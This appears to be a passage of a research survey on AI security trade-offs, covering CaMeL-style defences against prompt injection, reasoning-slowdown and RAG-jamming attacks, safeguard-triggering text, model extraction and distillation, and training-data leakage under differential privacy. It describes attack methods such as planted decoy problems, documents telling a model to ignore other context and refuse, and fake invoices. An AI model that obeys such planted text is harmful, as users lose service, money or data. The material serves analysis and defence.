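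Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the clerk's inbox to an attacker. The instruction may mislead the quarantined model, but that model can only fill in two values. The program has no line that forwards email, and nothing in the email can add one. The separation between the two models therefore stops this attack even without the policy.

If the attacker instead emails a fake invoice that looks like Acme's but gives his own account number, the program will work as intended and pay him. Only the policy can stop the payment. But the account number for a genuine invoice also comes from an email, so the same policy blocks genuine payments too.

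The clerk's company could avoid this problem if it already had Acme's account number on file. The program could then take the account number from the company's records and only the amount from the email. The agent still could not complete the task for a new supplier whose account number was not on file.

### Other honest tasks that it cannot do

A strict security policy causes problems for any task in which outside text supplies a sensitive value. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to invite a colleague to Slack using the email address on her website. A strict policy would treat that address as untrusted, even though the user told the agent to look there.

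CaMeL also works poorly when outside text determines the steps. A user might forward a customer's email and ask the agent to do whatever the customer needs. The privileged model can't write the program in advance, because the steps depend on whether the customer wants a refund, a new password or a copy of a receipt. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives an example in which the task was to read a file and follow its instructions. CaMeL's planner wrote a loop that could call any tool the file named, so with the policy checks off, the file's author could again control the agent.

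The planner also has to write code that handles each tool's output before seeing an example, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and adapt. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needed a full description of every tool's output format to be reasonably useful. Writing these descriptions is a modest job, and a developer does it once for each set of tools.

Open-ended tasks suit CaMeL least and are also the most dangerous for an ordinary agent. *AutoDojo* sorted banking tasks by how much the user left for the agent to decide. Its attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the request left the choice of action open, and 13.9% of the time when the request specified everything. An operator therefore could not safely have offered some of the usefulness lost with CaMeL anyway.

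### What CaMeL costs in tests

Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, both with and without its policy checks. They compared it with Randori, their own agent, which always enforces its policy but lets the planner declare in advance that a particular piece of outside text may be trusted. The table gives benign utility.

| System | With GPT-5.2 | With MiMo-v2.5 |
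|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy checks off | 66.7% | 70.8% |
| CaMeL, policy checks on | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Randori, no exemptions | not reported | 54.2% |
| Randori, exemptions allowed | 75.0% | 64.6% |

CaMeL failed to complete almost half of the tasks with its checks on that it could complete with them off. Because the test used only 16 different tasks, each figure has a margin of error of around 20 percentage points or more, and the smaller differences in the table could easily be due to chance. The agent in the first row still had some protection, because its two models were kept separate. The drop nevertheless appeared with both models tested, and Garby and colleagues cite a similar drop for another system, TypeGuard, which completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks with its policies off and 8 with them on.

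The checks prevented few attacks in return. With MiMo-v2.5, 4 of 382 completed attack runs succeeded without the checks, and none succeeded with them. About two thirds of the benchmark's banking attacks need an action that the honest program would never contain, so separating the two models is generally enough to stop them. An attacker who knew the design would avoid such attacks and send a fake invoice instead, so the checks are more valuable in practice than this test suggests.

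Randori's results with exemptions support the same conclusion. The agent failed to resist the attack in only 2 of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the attacker had replaced a file of payment instructions, and the exemption that lets the agent pay genuine bills also let it pay a false one.

Other tests of CaMeL also found large losses. *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on all of AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks without attacks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own design. In the GPT-4.1 tests in *Kairos*, CaMeL also completed fewer than half of the benign tasks. These figures come from researchers presenting a rival system, who may have spent less effort on making CaMeL work well. For example, leaving out the descriptions of output formats would lower its results. The figures are good evidence that CaMeL is hard to use well,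 but weaker evidence of how much usefulness a careful developer would lose.

The loss grows when an agent works by looking at a screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to such agents without its policy checks. The planner can't see the screen, so it has to write a branch for every cookie notice and error message that might appear. Its programs averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 for AgentDojo tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent completed 31 of 109 tasks at the first attempt (28.4%) and 62 at least once in five attempts (56.9%). The claim that the design retains up to 57% of a leading model's performance rests on the five-attempt figure. A user would get that performance only if something could reliably identify the successful attempt, and trying again doesn't undo actions such as sending the wrong email.

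Protection can also increase the number of tokens an agent uses. Foerster and colleagues' agent used 1.88 times as many as an undefended one. In *CapLite*'s tests on small models, CaMeL used 93,700 tokens per task, 3.3 times the undefended agent's 28,000. *CapLite*'s own design was about as useful as CaMeL but used only 17,100, which suggests that much of the extra computing is avoidable.

CaMeL's protection also depends on labels that follow the data everywhere, and Garby and colleagues found a gap in this tracking. When the program changes a variable because of a secret, such as a high bank balance, CaMeL labels the variable as secret. If the program leaves the variable unchanged because of that secret, the value still reveals something about the balance but carries no label. Garby and colleagues built their system on a mathematical proof that rules out such gaps, but the proof offers no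 protection when the planner has exempted the text of a fake invoice from the checks.

### Asking the user first

Asking the user to approve sensitive actions can let an agent complete tasks that a policy would otherwise block. TypeGuard's developers suggest this for tasks that no secure policy would allow. In the invoice example, the interpreter would pause before the payment and show the clerk the account, the amount and the fact that the account number came from an email. She could then catch a fake by comparing the account number with the one on an earlier invoice. If she saw only a request to pay Acme £4,200, she couldn't, because the request would look the same for a fake invoice as for a genuine one.

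Asking the user to approve actions does not stop a leak that involves no action the user would recognise. In EchoLeak, the data left when the user's program displayed Copilot's answer. Copilot never sent an email, so a rule requiring approval for every outgoing message would not have stopped the leak.

The banking results give a rough idea of how often a system would interrupt people if it asked them for approval instead of blocking actions. Turning on CaMeL's checks lost 14 of 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 16 of 48 with MiMo-v2.5. If the system had asked the user in those runs, about three in ten banking tasks would have involved at least one question. The rate would be lower for an agent that mostly reads and summarises.

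People may stop reading approval requests that they nearly always grant, a problem known as approval fatigue. If a clerk handles 30 payment requests a day and one in 2,000 is fraudulent, she would see a fraudulent one about every three months. AgentDojo has no human users, so its scores don't measure how likely she is to notice it or how much time people spend on approvals. If the test automatically approves every honest request, a design that asks about every payment could score as well as one that asks about none.

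Waiting for approval can also disrupt the rest of a task. *Kairos* tested a system that holds back an action's effect while the agent keeps working. On a benchmark of open-ended tasks, tasks that continued past one held action kept 90% of their utility, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%. An agent waiting for several approvals would probably have similar trouble, since later steps often depend on earlier ones.

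Because CaMeL writes its whole program in advance, a user could approve the plan once instead of approving each action. The clerk could realistically do this for the three-line invoice program, though she would approve it before anyone knew the account number. For an agent that operates a screen, she would have to read about 213 lines of code with about 40 branches.

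## How do attackers make an AI service unusable, and what do limits on use cost everyone else?

Attackers can flood an AI service with requests, send it inputs that take far more computing than usual, plant documents that make it refuse to answer, or trigger its safeguards on other people's requests. Limits on use, such as a cap on the length of an answer, make some of these attacks much more expensive. But they also cut off legitimate long tasks and keep out new users, and attackers with thousands of accounts can get around many of the limits. Providers also rely on these limits to stop rivals from copying their models.

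### Plain overload

In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends so many requests, usually from many machines at once, that honest users wait too long or get no answer. In January 2025, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek announced that it was limiting new registrations because of large-scale malicious attacks on its services. Existing users could still log in, so the limit affected new users, of whom there were many because DeepSeek's app had just reached the top of Apple's US download chart. A rush of honest users strains a service in much the same way as an attack, and outsiders could not tell how much of the trouble came from each.

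An ordinary website can answer most visitors by sending a stored page, which takes very little computation. An AI service has to compute nearly every answer afresh, so an attacker needs fewer requests to overload it, and fewer still if each request takes a lot of computation. The service can avoid some of this work by reusing earlier results from a shared cache, but response times may then reveal what other users asked.

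### Why a few expensive requests are enough

A language model generates its answer one token at a time, so the computation a request requires depends heavily on how many tokens the model produces. A service that can generate one million tokens a second can serve 2,000 requests a second if each takes 500 tokens, but 50 requests a second are enough to use all its capacity if each takes 20,000.

In general, if *a* is the share of requests that are attacks, and each costs *k* times as much as an honest one, the attacks take up

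*ak* / (*ak* + 1 − *a*)

of the computing. In the example *k* is 40, so attacks that make up 1% of requests use 29% of the computing, and attacks that make up 10% use 82%.

*ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that many subscribers pay a fixed fee, so the provider has to pay for the extra tokens. A company that builds its own product on a rented model usually pays by the token, so an attacker can run up a large bill for it without taking the product offline. *Persistent Billable State* (2026) calls such attacks "denial-of-wallet".

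### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) showed that two inputs of the same length can take very different amounts of time and energy to process. One reason is the way models split text into tokens. In the paper's example, a rare 16-letter word takes 4 tokens when spelt correctly and 7 with one wrong letter. Odd text can also make a translation model produce a longer output, and every extra output token needs another pass through the network.

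Attackers can search for the inputs that use the most energy or time in two ways. An attacker who has the model's parameters can calculate which changes to an input raise the model's energy use. An attacker without them can send many inputs, keep the slowest and recombine them. In tests on language models, these inputs, called "sponge examples", often raised both energy use and delay about thirtyfold. The effect on image models was smaller. A 50-character input to Microsoft's Azure translator raised its response time from about 1 millisecond to 6 seconds.

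*Energy-Latency Attacks* (2025), a survey, notes that an attacker without access to the model may need a prohibitively long time to find effective inputs, partly because the target takes longer to respond as the inputs improve. *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs* (2026) describes later attacks that avoid this search by poisoning a model's training data or altering its parameters so that it does more work than it should.

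Shumailov and colleagues propose that operators work out the most energy or time a legitimate input should need and stop processing any input that exceeds that limit. This works well when legitimate inputs of the same length need similar amounts of computation. It works less well for newer models, because they use more computation on harder questions by design.

### Making a reasoning model overthink

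A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, often hidden from the user, before it answers. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in documents that such a model reads while answering a question. The model worked through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answered the real question, usually about as accurately as it did without the decoy.

Of the nine models tested, OpenAI's o1 had the largest increase. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, its average rose from 160 reasoning tokens to 7,440, or 46 times as many. On another set, FreshQA, it rose from 570 to 7,150, or 13 times as many, though the number of extra tokens was nearly the same. The multiple depends mainly on how little reasoning the question needed without the attack, so an operator planning capacity should look at the number of extra tokens instead.

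Newer models did not resist the attack better. Under attack, Claude 3.7 Sonnet used 1,710 reasoning tokens and Fable 5 used 3,900. Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in the files that coding agents read. The agent OpenCode, running the Kimi K2.6 model, used up to 12.7 times as many reasoning tokens as it did without the decoys, while Claude Code used at most 2.8 times as many. All the finished programs passed their tests, so they would have given a user no reason to suspect an attack.

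Liu and colleagues studied attackers who type the prompts themselves. They trained a model to write short, natural-sounding problems that make other models reason for as long as possible. They sped up the training by using a small network to predict the length of the reasoning from the target model's activations, instead of waiting for the full answer. The prompts made reasoning models, including commercial ones, produce an average of 19,263 reasoning tokens.

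A filter that looked for such prompts gave no false alarms on two sets of honest questions, but it caught only 0.2% of the attacks. Adding a check on the first 2,000 tokens of output raised the detection rate to 1.6%. The attack looks like an honest hard question, so a stricter filter would probably block people who ask hard questions.

Cleaning the documents works better against planted decoys. Kumar and colleagues had another model remove everything irrelevant to the user's question. This eliminated the extra reasoning when the attacker had tailored the decoy to the document's subject, but it also removed useful information and cut accuracy by roughly half. They suggest setting the amount of reasoning based only on the user's question, which an attacker can't change. A user who asks a short question about a difficult contract might then get too little reasoning.

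### When every step is within the limit

A cap on the length of each answer does not limit how many answers an agent generates during a task. In *Beyond Max Tokens*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a malicious tool server, a program that offers an agent extra functions. Its replies led agents through long chains of wordy tool calls before giving them the correct result. This raised the cost of a query up to 658-fold, while the task still succeeded.

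A tool can make an agent waste calls without giving it false information. In *OverServe* (2026), a tool accurately reported the progress of a background update that never depended on the agent's calls. In the two runs described, the agent made 42 calls, 8.4 times the normal number, and 38 of them were status checks. An operator can prevent this by setting a budget for the whole task, but a legitimate task that needs many steps may then run out of budget before it finishes, after the customer has paid for most of it.

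### Documents that stop a system from answering

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system fetches the documents most similar to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Anyone who can add a document to the collection, such as a customer who writes a review, may be able to stop the assistant from answering a chosen question. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) call this jamming in *Machine Against the RAG*. A restaurant owner could use it to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries.

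Researchers took 100 questions from each of two large datasets and added one "blocker" document for each question. Each blocker began with its question, so the system retrieved it more than 97% of the time. An automated search chose the rest of the words to push the answer toward a refusal. Although the system normally retrieved four other documents with the blocker, six open models stopped answering between 28% and 73% of the questions they had answered before. In a small test with ten questions, the blockers stopped three commercial models from answering 10% to 30%.

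The system never retrieved a blocker for any other question, so an operator who watches only the overall refusal rate would hardly notice the attack. Users are unlikely to notice it either, because models often decline to answer for lack of information, and nobody can fact-check a refusal.

A limit on queries makes this attack harder, because the search for one blocker document took about 5,000 queries on average (160 rounds of 32 candidate documents). The attacker can't easily avoid the limit by practising on another model, since a blocker made for one open model worked on another at most 19% of the time. But a simpler version of the attack needs no search. The document just tells the model to ignore everything else and decline to answer, which stopped up to 90% of questions on some open models. This works only if the model follows instructions in the text it retrieves.

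Models with higher safety scores were easier to jam, probably because the attack exploits their readiness to refuse. *Hoist with His Own Petard* (2025) also exploits refusals, using planted text that directs the model's attention to a forbidden request so that it refuses the user's harmless question. *CODE* (2026) uses planted documents too, but relies on contradictions to make reasoning models overthink. Operators could accept documents only from trusted authors, though a review site that did so would lose most of its honest reviews.

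### Setting off a safeguard on purpose

Safeguard classifiers block some legitimate requests by mistake, and an attacker can cause such mistakes deliberately. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, searched for short pieces of text that make a classifier flag any request containing them. About 30 characters of seemingly harmless text made Llama Guard 3, an open classifier, block over 97% of legitimate requests.

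For this attack, the attacker has to know the classifier's parameters and get his text into the template that the victim's software adds to every request, for example by tricking the victim into installing an altered template. Someone with that much access could often disable the software outright, but the refusals are harder to trace because they seem to come from an overcautious filter.

Raising the classifier's threshold would let more misuse through. Developers could instead test classifiers on harmless requests that an attacker has altered, as well as on disguised harmful requests. Some safeguards are reasoning models, and *From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that planted text can make such a model reason for so long that, if there is a time limit, the system must either block legitimate actions or let unchecked ones through.

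### Who pays for the limits

A cap on output length is the most direct defence against requests that take a lot of computation. In the earlier example, a cap of 4,000 tokens raises the number of requests an attacker needs from 50 a second to 250. The cap also cuts off every answer to a legitimate user that needs more than 4,000 tokens, such as a long program or a difficult proof.

Liu and colleagues simulated this trade-off on a server with eight graphics processors that handled one request at a time. They replaced 10% of the honest requests with attacks.

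| Cap on output | Computing time taken by attacks | Drop in honest requests served per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 tokens | 27.4% | 28.5% |
| 8,000 tokens | 43.0% | 34.1% |
| 16,000 tokens | 57.2% | 44.7% |
| 32,000 tokens | 64.3% | 49.8% |

Even with harmless replacements, the server would have handled 10% fewer honest requests. The figures are also rough. The two columns should nearly match on a server that is always busy, so the gap at higher caps suggests that the remaining honest requests happened to be quicker than average. Because the honest requests were short factual questions, the attacks look more demanding than they would next to long programming tasks. Still, the simulation shows why a cap is hard to choose. The attacks did the most harm at caps of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens, which Liu and colleagues say providers often allow because lower caps spoil honest answers.

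Rate limits restrict how much each account can use in a given time, and their effectiveness depends on whether they count requests or tokens. If the service in the example allows each account one request a second, an attacker can use all its capacity with 50 accounts by asking for 20,000 tokens each time. If it allows each account an average of 500 tokens a second, he needs 2,000 accounts, however he words his requests. The token limit also restricts honest heavy users, since one 20,000-token task uses up 40 seconds of a researcher's allowance. A provider can let her save unused allowance for such tasks, but an attacker can also save his and use it all at once.

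During an attack, a provider can also serve its established customers first. Suppose these customers need 600,000 of the million tokens a second, honest newcomers need 200,000, and attackers with new accounts demand 1.6 million. If the service divides its capacity in proportion to demand, everyone gets about 42% of what they ask for. If it serves established customers first, they get everything they need, but honest newcomers get only about 22% of what they need. This may be the right choice when a hospital depends on the service, but it makes the service almost useless to someone who has just signed up.

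Regional blocks are cruder still. They shut out every honest user in a region, while an attacker can route his traffic through another country.

### Copying part of a model

Limits on use also protect the model from rivals who want to copy it, because copying it through its interface requires sending queries. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) lists several components that researchers have extracted from language models this way, including the prompts behind them and the method for choosing each word.

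Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. This layer turns a list of *d* internal numbers, *h*, into one score for every token in the vocabulary:

scores = *W* · *h*

The vocabulary might have 50,000 tokens, but if *d* is 1,024, every list of scores is a mixture of the same 1,024 columns of *W*. Once an attacker has collected 1,024 sufficiently different lists, any further list is a combination of those. The attacker can find *d* by counting how many lists it takes before new ones add nothing, and can work out *W* from the collected lists, apart from a change of coordinates that doesn't affect the scores.

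Providers didn't return full lists of scores, but some interfaces showed the probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let developers raise the score of any token. An attacker could raise each token's score enough to put it in the visible list, then subtract the amount added.

The extraction cost under $20 and showed that *d* was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. Carlini and colleagues estimated that extracting the same layer of the larger gpt-3.5-turbo would cost under $2,000. A quota large enough for a small business would hardly stop an attack that cheap. The last layer can't produce answers without the rest of the model, so the researchers were still far from having a working copy. After they reported the flaw, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces, mainly to keep customers from combining the two features.

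### Distillation through thousands of accounts

A rival can also imitate a model without recovering any of its parameters, by training another model on its answers. This is called distillation. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions, but most providers forbid competitors from distilling their models.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributes over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax reportedly moved nearly half the traffic in its campaign to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

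This account comes from Anthropic, and Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports it as Anthropic's claim. Anthropic says it identified the companies from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from others in the industry. It competes with all three, and it uses the same post to argue for limits on chip exports. It also says the three companies' progress depends in significant part on American models, but gives no measurement of how much they gained.

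If the totals are right, a quota per account can do little. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account, which an honest developer could easily reach. Anthropic says one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. With 20,000 accounts, an attacker could also demand ten times the capacity of the service in the earlier example, even if each account used only 500 tokens a second.

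The regional block did not stop the copying either. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China, but the companies allegedly bought access through resellers. The block still shuts out developers in China who follow the rules.

Anthropic has since built classifiers designed to detect coordinated use across many accounts. A single request for careful data analysis looks harmless, and the copying becomes apparent only when the request is repeated across hundreds of accounts. Anthropic has also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it says fraudsters used most. Students and small companies therefore face more checks because of what much larger companies allegedly did.

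### What honest users lose when providers hide information

Providers can make a model harder to copy by withholding token probabilities, which give someone copying the model more information than the chosen word alone. But developers also use these probabilities to see how sure a model is. For example, a company that sorts insurance claims could send the uncertain ones to a person. Without the probabilities, the company can ask the model the same question repeatedly and count the answers. If the model chooses "approve" 80% of the time, an estimate of that figure has a typical error of about 9 percentage points after 20 repetitions and 4 points after 100. The company pays for up to 100 answers to approximate a number the model had already computed.

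Researchers use token probabilities to compare models and to test whether a model has memorised a text. They can do this on open-weight models, but the results may not hold for the commercial models that most people use.

Hiding the reasoning text also partly protects against copying, since a rival could otherwise train on the steps as well as the answers. But rivals can still try to recover the reasoning. Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and that Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. A filter that blocks such prompts may also block a teacher's request for a worked solution.

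Developers who can't see a model's reasoning have trouble finding out why an answer went wrong, and they are more exposed to slowdown attacks. Kumar and colleagues suggest monitoring the reasoning for decoy problems, because the model solves them there in full. When only the provider can read the reasoning, a company whose agent has opened a poisoned web page gets a correct answer and a larger bill, but can't see why the bill is larger.

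## What private information can leak from an AI system, and what does preventing it cost?

An AI system can leak passages from its training data and private material from its prompt. The timing and size of its messages can also reveal what a user is asking about, even when the messages are encrypted. Protecting training data with a mathematical guarantee makes a model much less capable. VaultGemma, a language model Google trained this way in 2025, performs about as well as unprotected models from roughly five years earlier. Hiding message timing and size has smaller drawbacks, usually slightly slower responses or some extra network traffic. All of these leaks can happen without prompt injection, and even if the provider doesn't store users' prompts.

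### Memorised text

A language model has memorised a passage if training has made the passage so probable that the model can reproduce it. Training-data extraction means getting the model to reproduce such a passage. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test, in which researchers give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage from its training text and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50. One wrong word counts as a failure, so the test misses passages that the model remembers almost perfectly.

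In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to recover whole books from commercial models. Without a jailbreak, they got 76.8% of the first Harry Potter novel from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from Grok 3. With a jailbreak, they got 95.8% of it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 4.0% from GPT-4.1, which refused to continue after the first chapter. In most of their experiments on other books, they recovered 10% or less.

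A famous novel is close to the worst case for extraction, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. A patient's letter that appears once in the training data is much harder to extract, and the attacker would usually need to know how it begins. The experiments show that commercial safeguards don't reliably stop the extraction of text that a model has memorised well, but the experiments are weak evidence about the extraction of personal data.

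### Membership inference against language models

An attacker who can't extract a record can still try membership inference, which means guessing whether the record was in the training data. In the simplest version, he guesses that it was if the model's error on it is below a cutoff. This doesn't work well, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. In stronger attacks, he trains reference models, some with the record and some without it, and checks which group the target model resembles more.

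Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 models on web text to test membership inference at scale. They measured success by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), which is the chance that the attack scores a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing gives 0.5. With 128 reference models per attack, the AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70 for models of 10 million to a billion parameters trained for one pass over their data. Even this limited success required many reference models, and few attackers could afford to train 128 the size of a commercial model.

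Some earlier studies reported an AUC of about 0.8, but Hayes and colleagues explain that they compared training texts with texts written after the model's training ended, so an attack could succeed just by recognising newer material. Membership is also hard to define for ordinary language. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a text outside the training data may largely overlap with texts inside it.

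Fine-tuned models are much more exposed. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, such as a hospital's letters. In *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026) attacked small fine-tuned models without privacy protection. The attacks reached an average AUC of 0.98 to 1.00 when the attacker had a reference model trained on similar data from the same source, and 0.88 to 0.97 with only a general-purpose reference model. The weak results on web text therefore offer little reassurance to a hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters.

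### Why a low average can hide a serious leak

Suppose two attacks each try to tell which of 2,000 people had records in the training data, when 1,000 of them did. The first has a 51% chance of being right about each person, which is hardly better than a coin toss. The second identifies 40 of the people whose records were in the data with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, so it is also right about 51% of the time even though it has exposed 40 people.

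A better measure is the share of members that an attack finds (its true positive rate) when it wrongly flags very few non-members, say 1% or 0.1% (its false positive rate). *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports an attack that found 19.8% of members at a false positive rate of 1% on one dataset, and 2.6% at 0.1% on another.

As with misuse filters, the false positive rate has to be low because the targets are usually rare. If 100 of 10,000 people tested are members, the attack with the 1% rate would correctly flag about 20 people and wrongly flag 99. If half the people tested are members, about 95% of those flagged would be members. An employer who already suspects that a worker joined a particular medical study is therefore more dangerous than a stranger testing a whole city.

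### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what a system outputs. A randomised procedure *M*, such as training a model, is differentially private if

P[*M*(*D*₁) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^*ε* · P[*M*(*D*₂) ∈ *S*] + *δ*

for any two datasets *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in one record, and for any set *S* of possible results. The privacy budget *ε* (epsilon) limits how much more likely any result can be with one dataset than with the other. A smaller *ε* gives stronger privacy. The tiny number *δ* allows for rare failures of this limit.

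If we ignore *δ*, Bayes' rule turns the definition into a limit on what an attacker can learn. Seeing the model can multiply his odds that a record was in the data by at most e^*ε*. If he starts at even odds, his certainty can therefore reach at most

e^*ε* / (1 + e^*ε*).

| *ε* | Odds multiply by at most | Certainty, starting from 50% | Certainty, starting from 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 73% | 0.27% |
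| 2 | 7.4 | 88% | 0.73% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 75% |

At *ε* = 8, the guarantee gives almost no protection to someone who an attacker already thinks has a 50% chance of being in the data. But the guarantee is a limit on the strongest possible attack, and real attacks are usually less successful. When Marek and colleagues fine-tuned with *ε* = 8, the average AUC of their strongest attack fell from nearly 1 to between 0.73 and 0.78.

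At *ε* = 0.1, the researchers still report an average AUC of 0.61 to 0.64. This is higher than the guarantee should permit, because the formula above limits the AUC to about 0.525 when training records are chosen at random. These scores probably overstate the leak, perhaps because the researchers report the best result from a search over attack settings.

### Training with clipped gradients and noise

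Developers usually train a differentially private model with a method called DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the program computes a gradient for a batch of examples. The gradient is a list of numbers that tells it how to change each parameter to lower the loss. DP-SGD computes a separate gradient *g*ᵢ for each example and clips any that is longer than a limit *C*:

clipped *g*ᵢ = *g*ᵢ · min(1, *C*/‖*g*ᵢ‖)

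After clipping, no example can contribute more than *C*, however unusual it is. The program then adds up the clipped gradients, adds random noise and divides by the batch size *B*:

update = (Σ clipped *g*ᵢ + *σC* · *z*) / *B*

Here *z* is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve, one for each parameter, and *σ* sets the amount of noise. The noise is proportional to *C*, so it can hide the largest contribution a single example can make.

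Every update reveals a little more about the training data. A program called a privacy accountant adds up this privacy loss over all the updates, and the developer chooses the amount of noise and the number of updates to keep the total within a set limit. Picking each batch at random helps because an attacker can't tell which updates used a given record.

The noise requires very large batches. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, trained a model with about a billion parameters and *σ* of about 0.61. A billion random numbers of that size form a noise vector about 19,000 times as long as *C*. Dividing by *B*, which was about 518,000 text sequences in their training, shrinks the vector to about 4% of *C*. With batches of 1,000 and the same noise, the vector would still be 19 times the maximum length of an averaged gradient after the division, and the model would learn very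 little.

Large batches take a lot of computing. VaultGemma was trained for 100,000 updates on large batches of 1,024-token sequences, or about 53 trillion tokens in total. The rule of thumb that Hayes and colleagues followed, 20 tokens per parameter, would give about 20 billion tokens for this one-billion-parameter model. Developers often train small models on many more tokens than that rule suggests, but 53 trillion is still an enormous amount for a model of this size.

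### What VaultGemma lost

VaultGemma has a privacy budget of *ε* ≤ 2. Sinha and colleagues compared it with Gemma 3 1B, an unprotected Google model of the same size, and with a version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.8% | 71.3% | 51.1% |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1% | 61.0% | 47.9% |
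| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2% | 49.3% | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2% | 39.8% | 6.0% |

The loss is largest on general knowledge, probably because a model often has to learn a fact from a few texts, and the method limits what it can learn from any one of them. Gemma 3 was also a newer design with different training data, so the privacy method may not account for the whole gap.

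In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) examined VaultGemma as their example of private pretraining. They had models write encyclopedia articles and used a program to check each claim. On science topics, 39.5% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, which is larger than VaultGemma but was trained on the same mixture of data. VaultGemma did about as well as GPT-2 XL, which scored 39.1% even though the articles were written after its release. The automatic checks often disagreed with human judges, but both found more errors in privately trained models.

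Ramesh and colleagues found that the noise added in private training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones, so the model tends to state something false instead of leaving out a fact it hasn't learned. A hospital that chose private training to protect its patients could end up with an assistant that gives its doctors more false information.

Fine-tuning with a privacy guarantee takes less computation than training a whole model, but it may add little to the model's knowledge. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, an older open model, on new Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning without privacy raised the share of correct claims about AI topics from 32.9% to 37.7%. With a privacy guarantee of *ε* = 8, the share was 31.6%, so the training had no measurable benefit. On science topics, private fine-tuning produced about a third of the improvement achieved without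 privacy. It didn't damage the model's existing knowledge.

They also trained GPT-2 on invented facts. Without noise, it learned facts that appeared once in each pass through the data. At *ε* = 30, a fact had to appear 60 times per pass to be learned, and at *ε* = 13 or below the model learned none. These exact thresholds come from a very small dataset and won't apply to large models. VaultGemma learned some facts at *ε* = 2, helped by its huge batches.

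In return, VaultGemma showed no sign of memorisation, exact or approximate, when Sinha and colleagues ran the 50-token test on roughly a million training samples. Every unprotected Gemma model they tested showed some. But the formal guarantee covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and each copy counts separately. For a passage that appears in seven sequences, the privacy budgets add up to 14, which would allow an attacker who starts at even odds to become practically certain.

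### Who loses most

Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov found in 2019, in a paper that Ramesh and colleagues cite, that accuracy falls most for groups with few examples in the training data. Clipping and noise both contribute. Suppose a hospital trains a model on 100,000 letters, and 50 of them concern patients with a rare disease. The model predicts those letters badly at first, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them the most. The gradients from thousands of letters about common diseases add up to a signal larger than the noise, but the gradients from the 50 may not.

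A method that hides whether one patient was in the data also makes it harder to learn from 50 similar patients, and the hospital can't avoid this just by setting *ε* more carefully. These patients account for so few of the letters that the model's overall accuracy would hardly change if it failed on all of them. The hospital would have to measure accuracy separately for each group, and it might have too few test cases for the smallest groups.

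### Private examples in the prompt

Many operators put private data in the prompt instead of training a model on it. With in-context learning, the prompt contains solved examples, such as past patients' symptoms and the urgency a nurse assigned to each, and the model follows their pattern when it gets a new case. A user may be able to get the model to reveal the examples.

Choi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *ContextLeak*, audited ways of protecting such examples. The auditor prepares a canary, a made-up record with an unmistakable string of characters. A coin toss decides whether the canary replaces one of the private examples. The auditor then sends a question designed to make the model respond differently if the canary is there, and guesses from the output how the coin fell. After many rounds, the guesses give a lower limit on the real *ε*:

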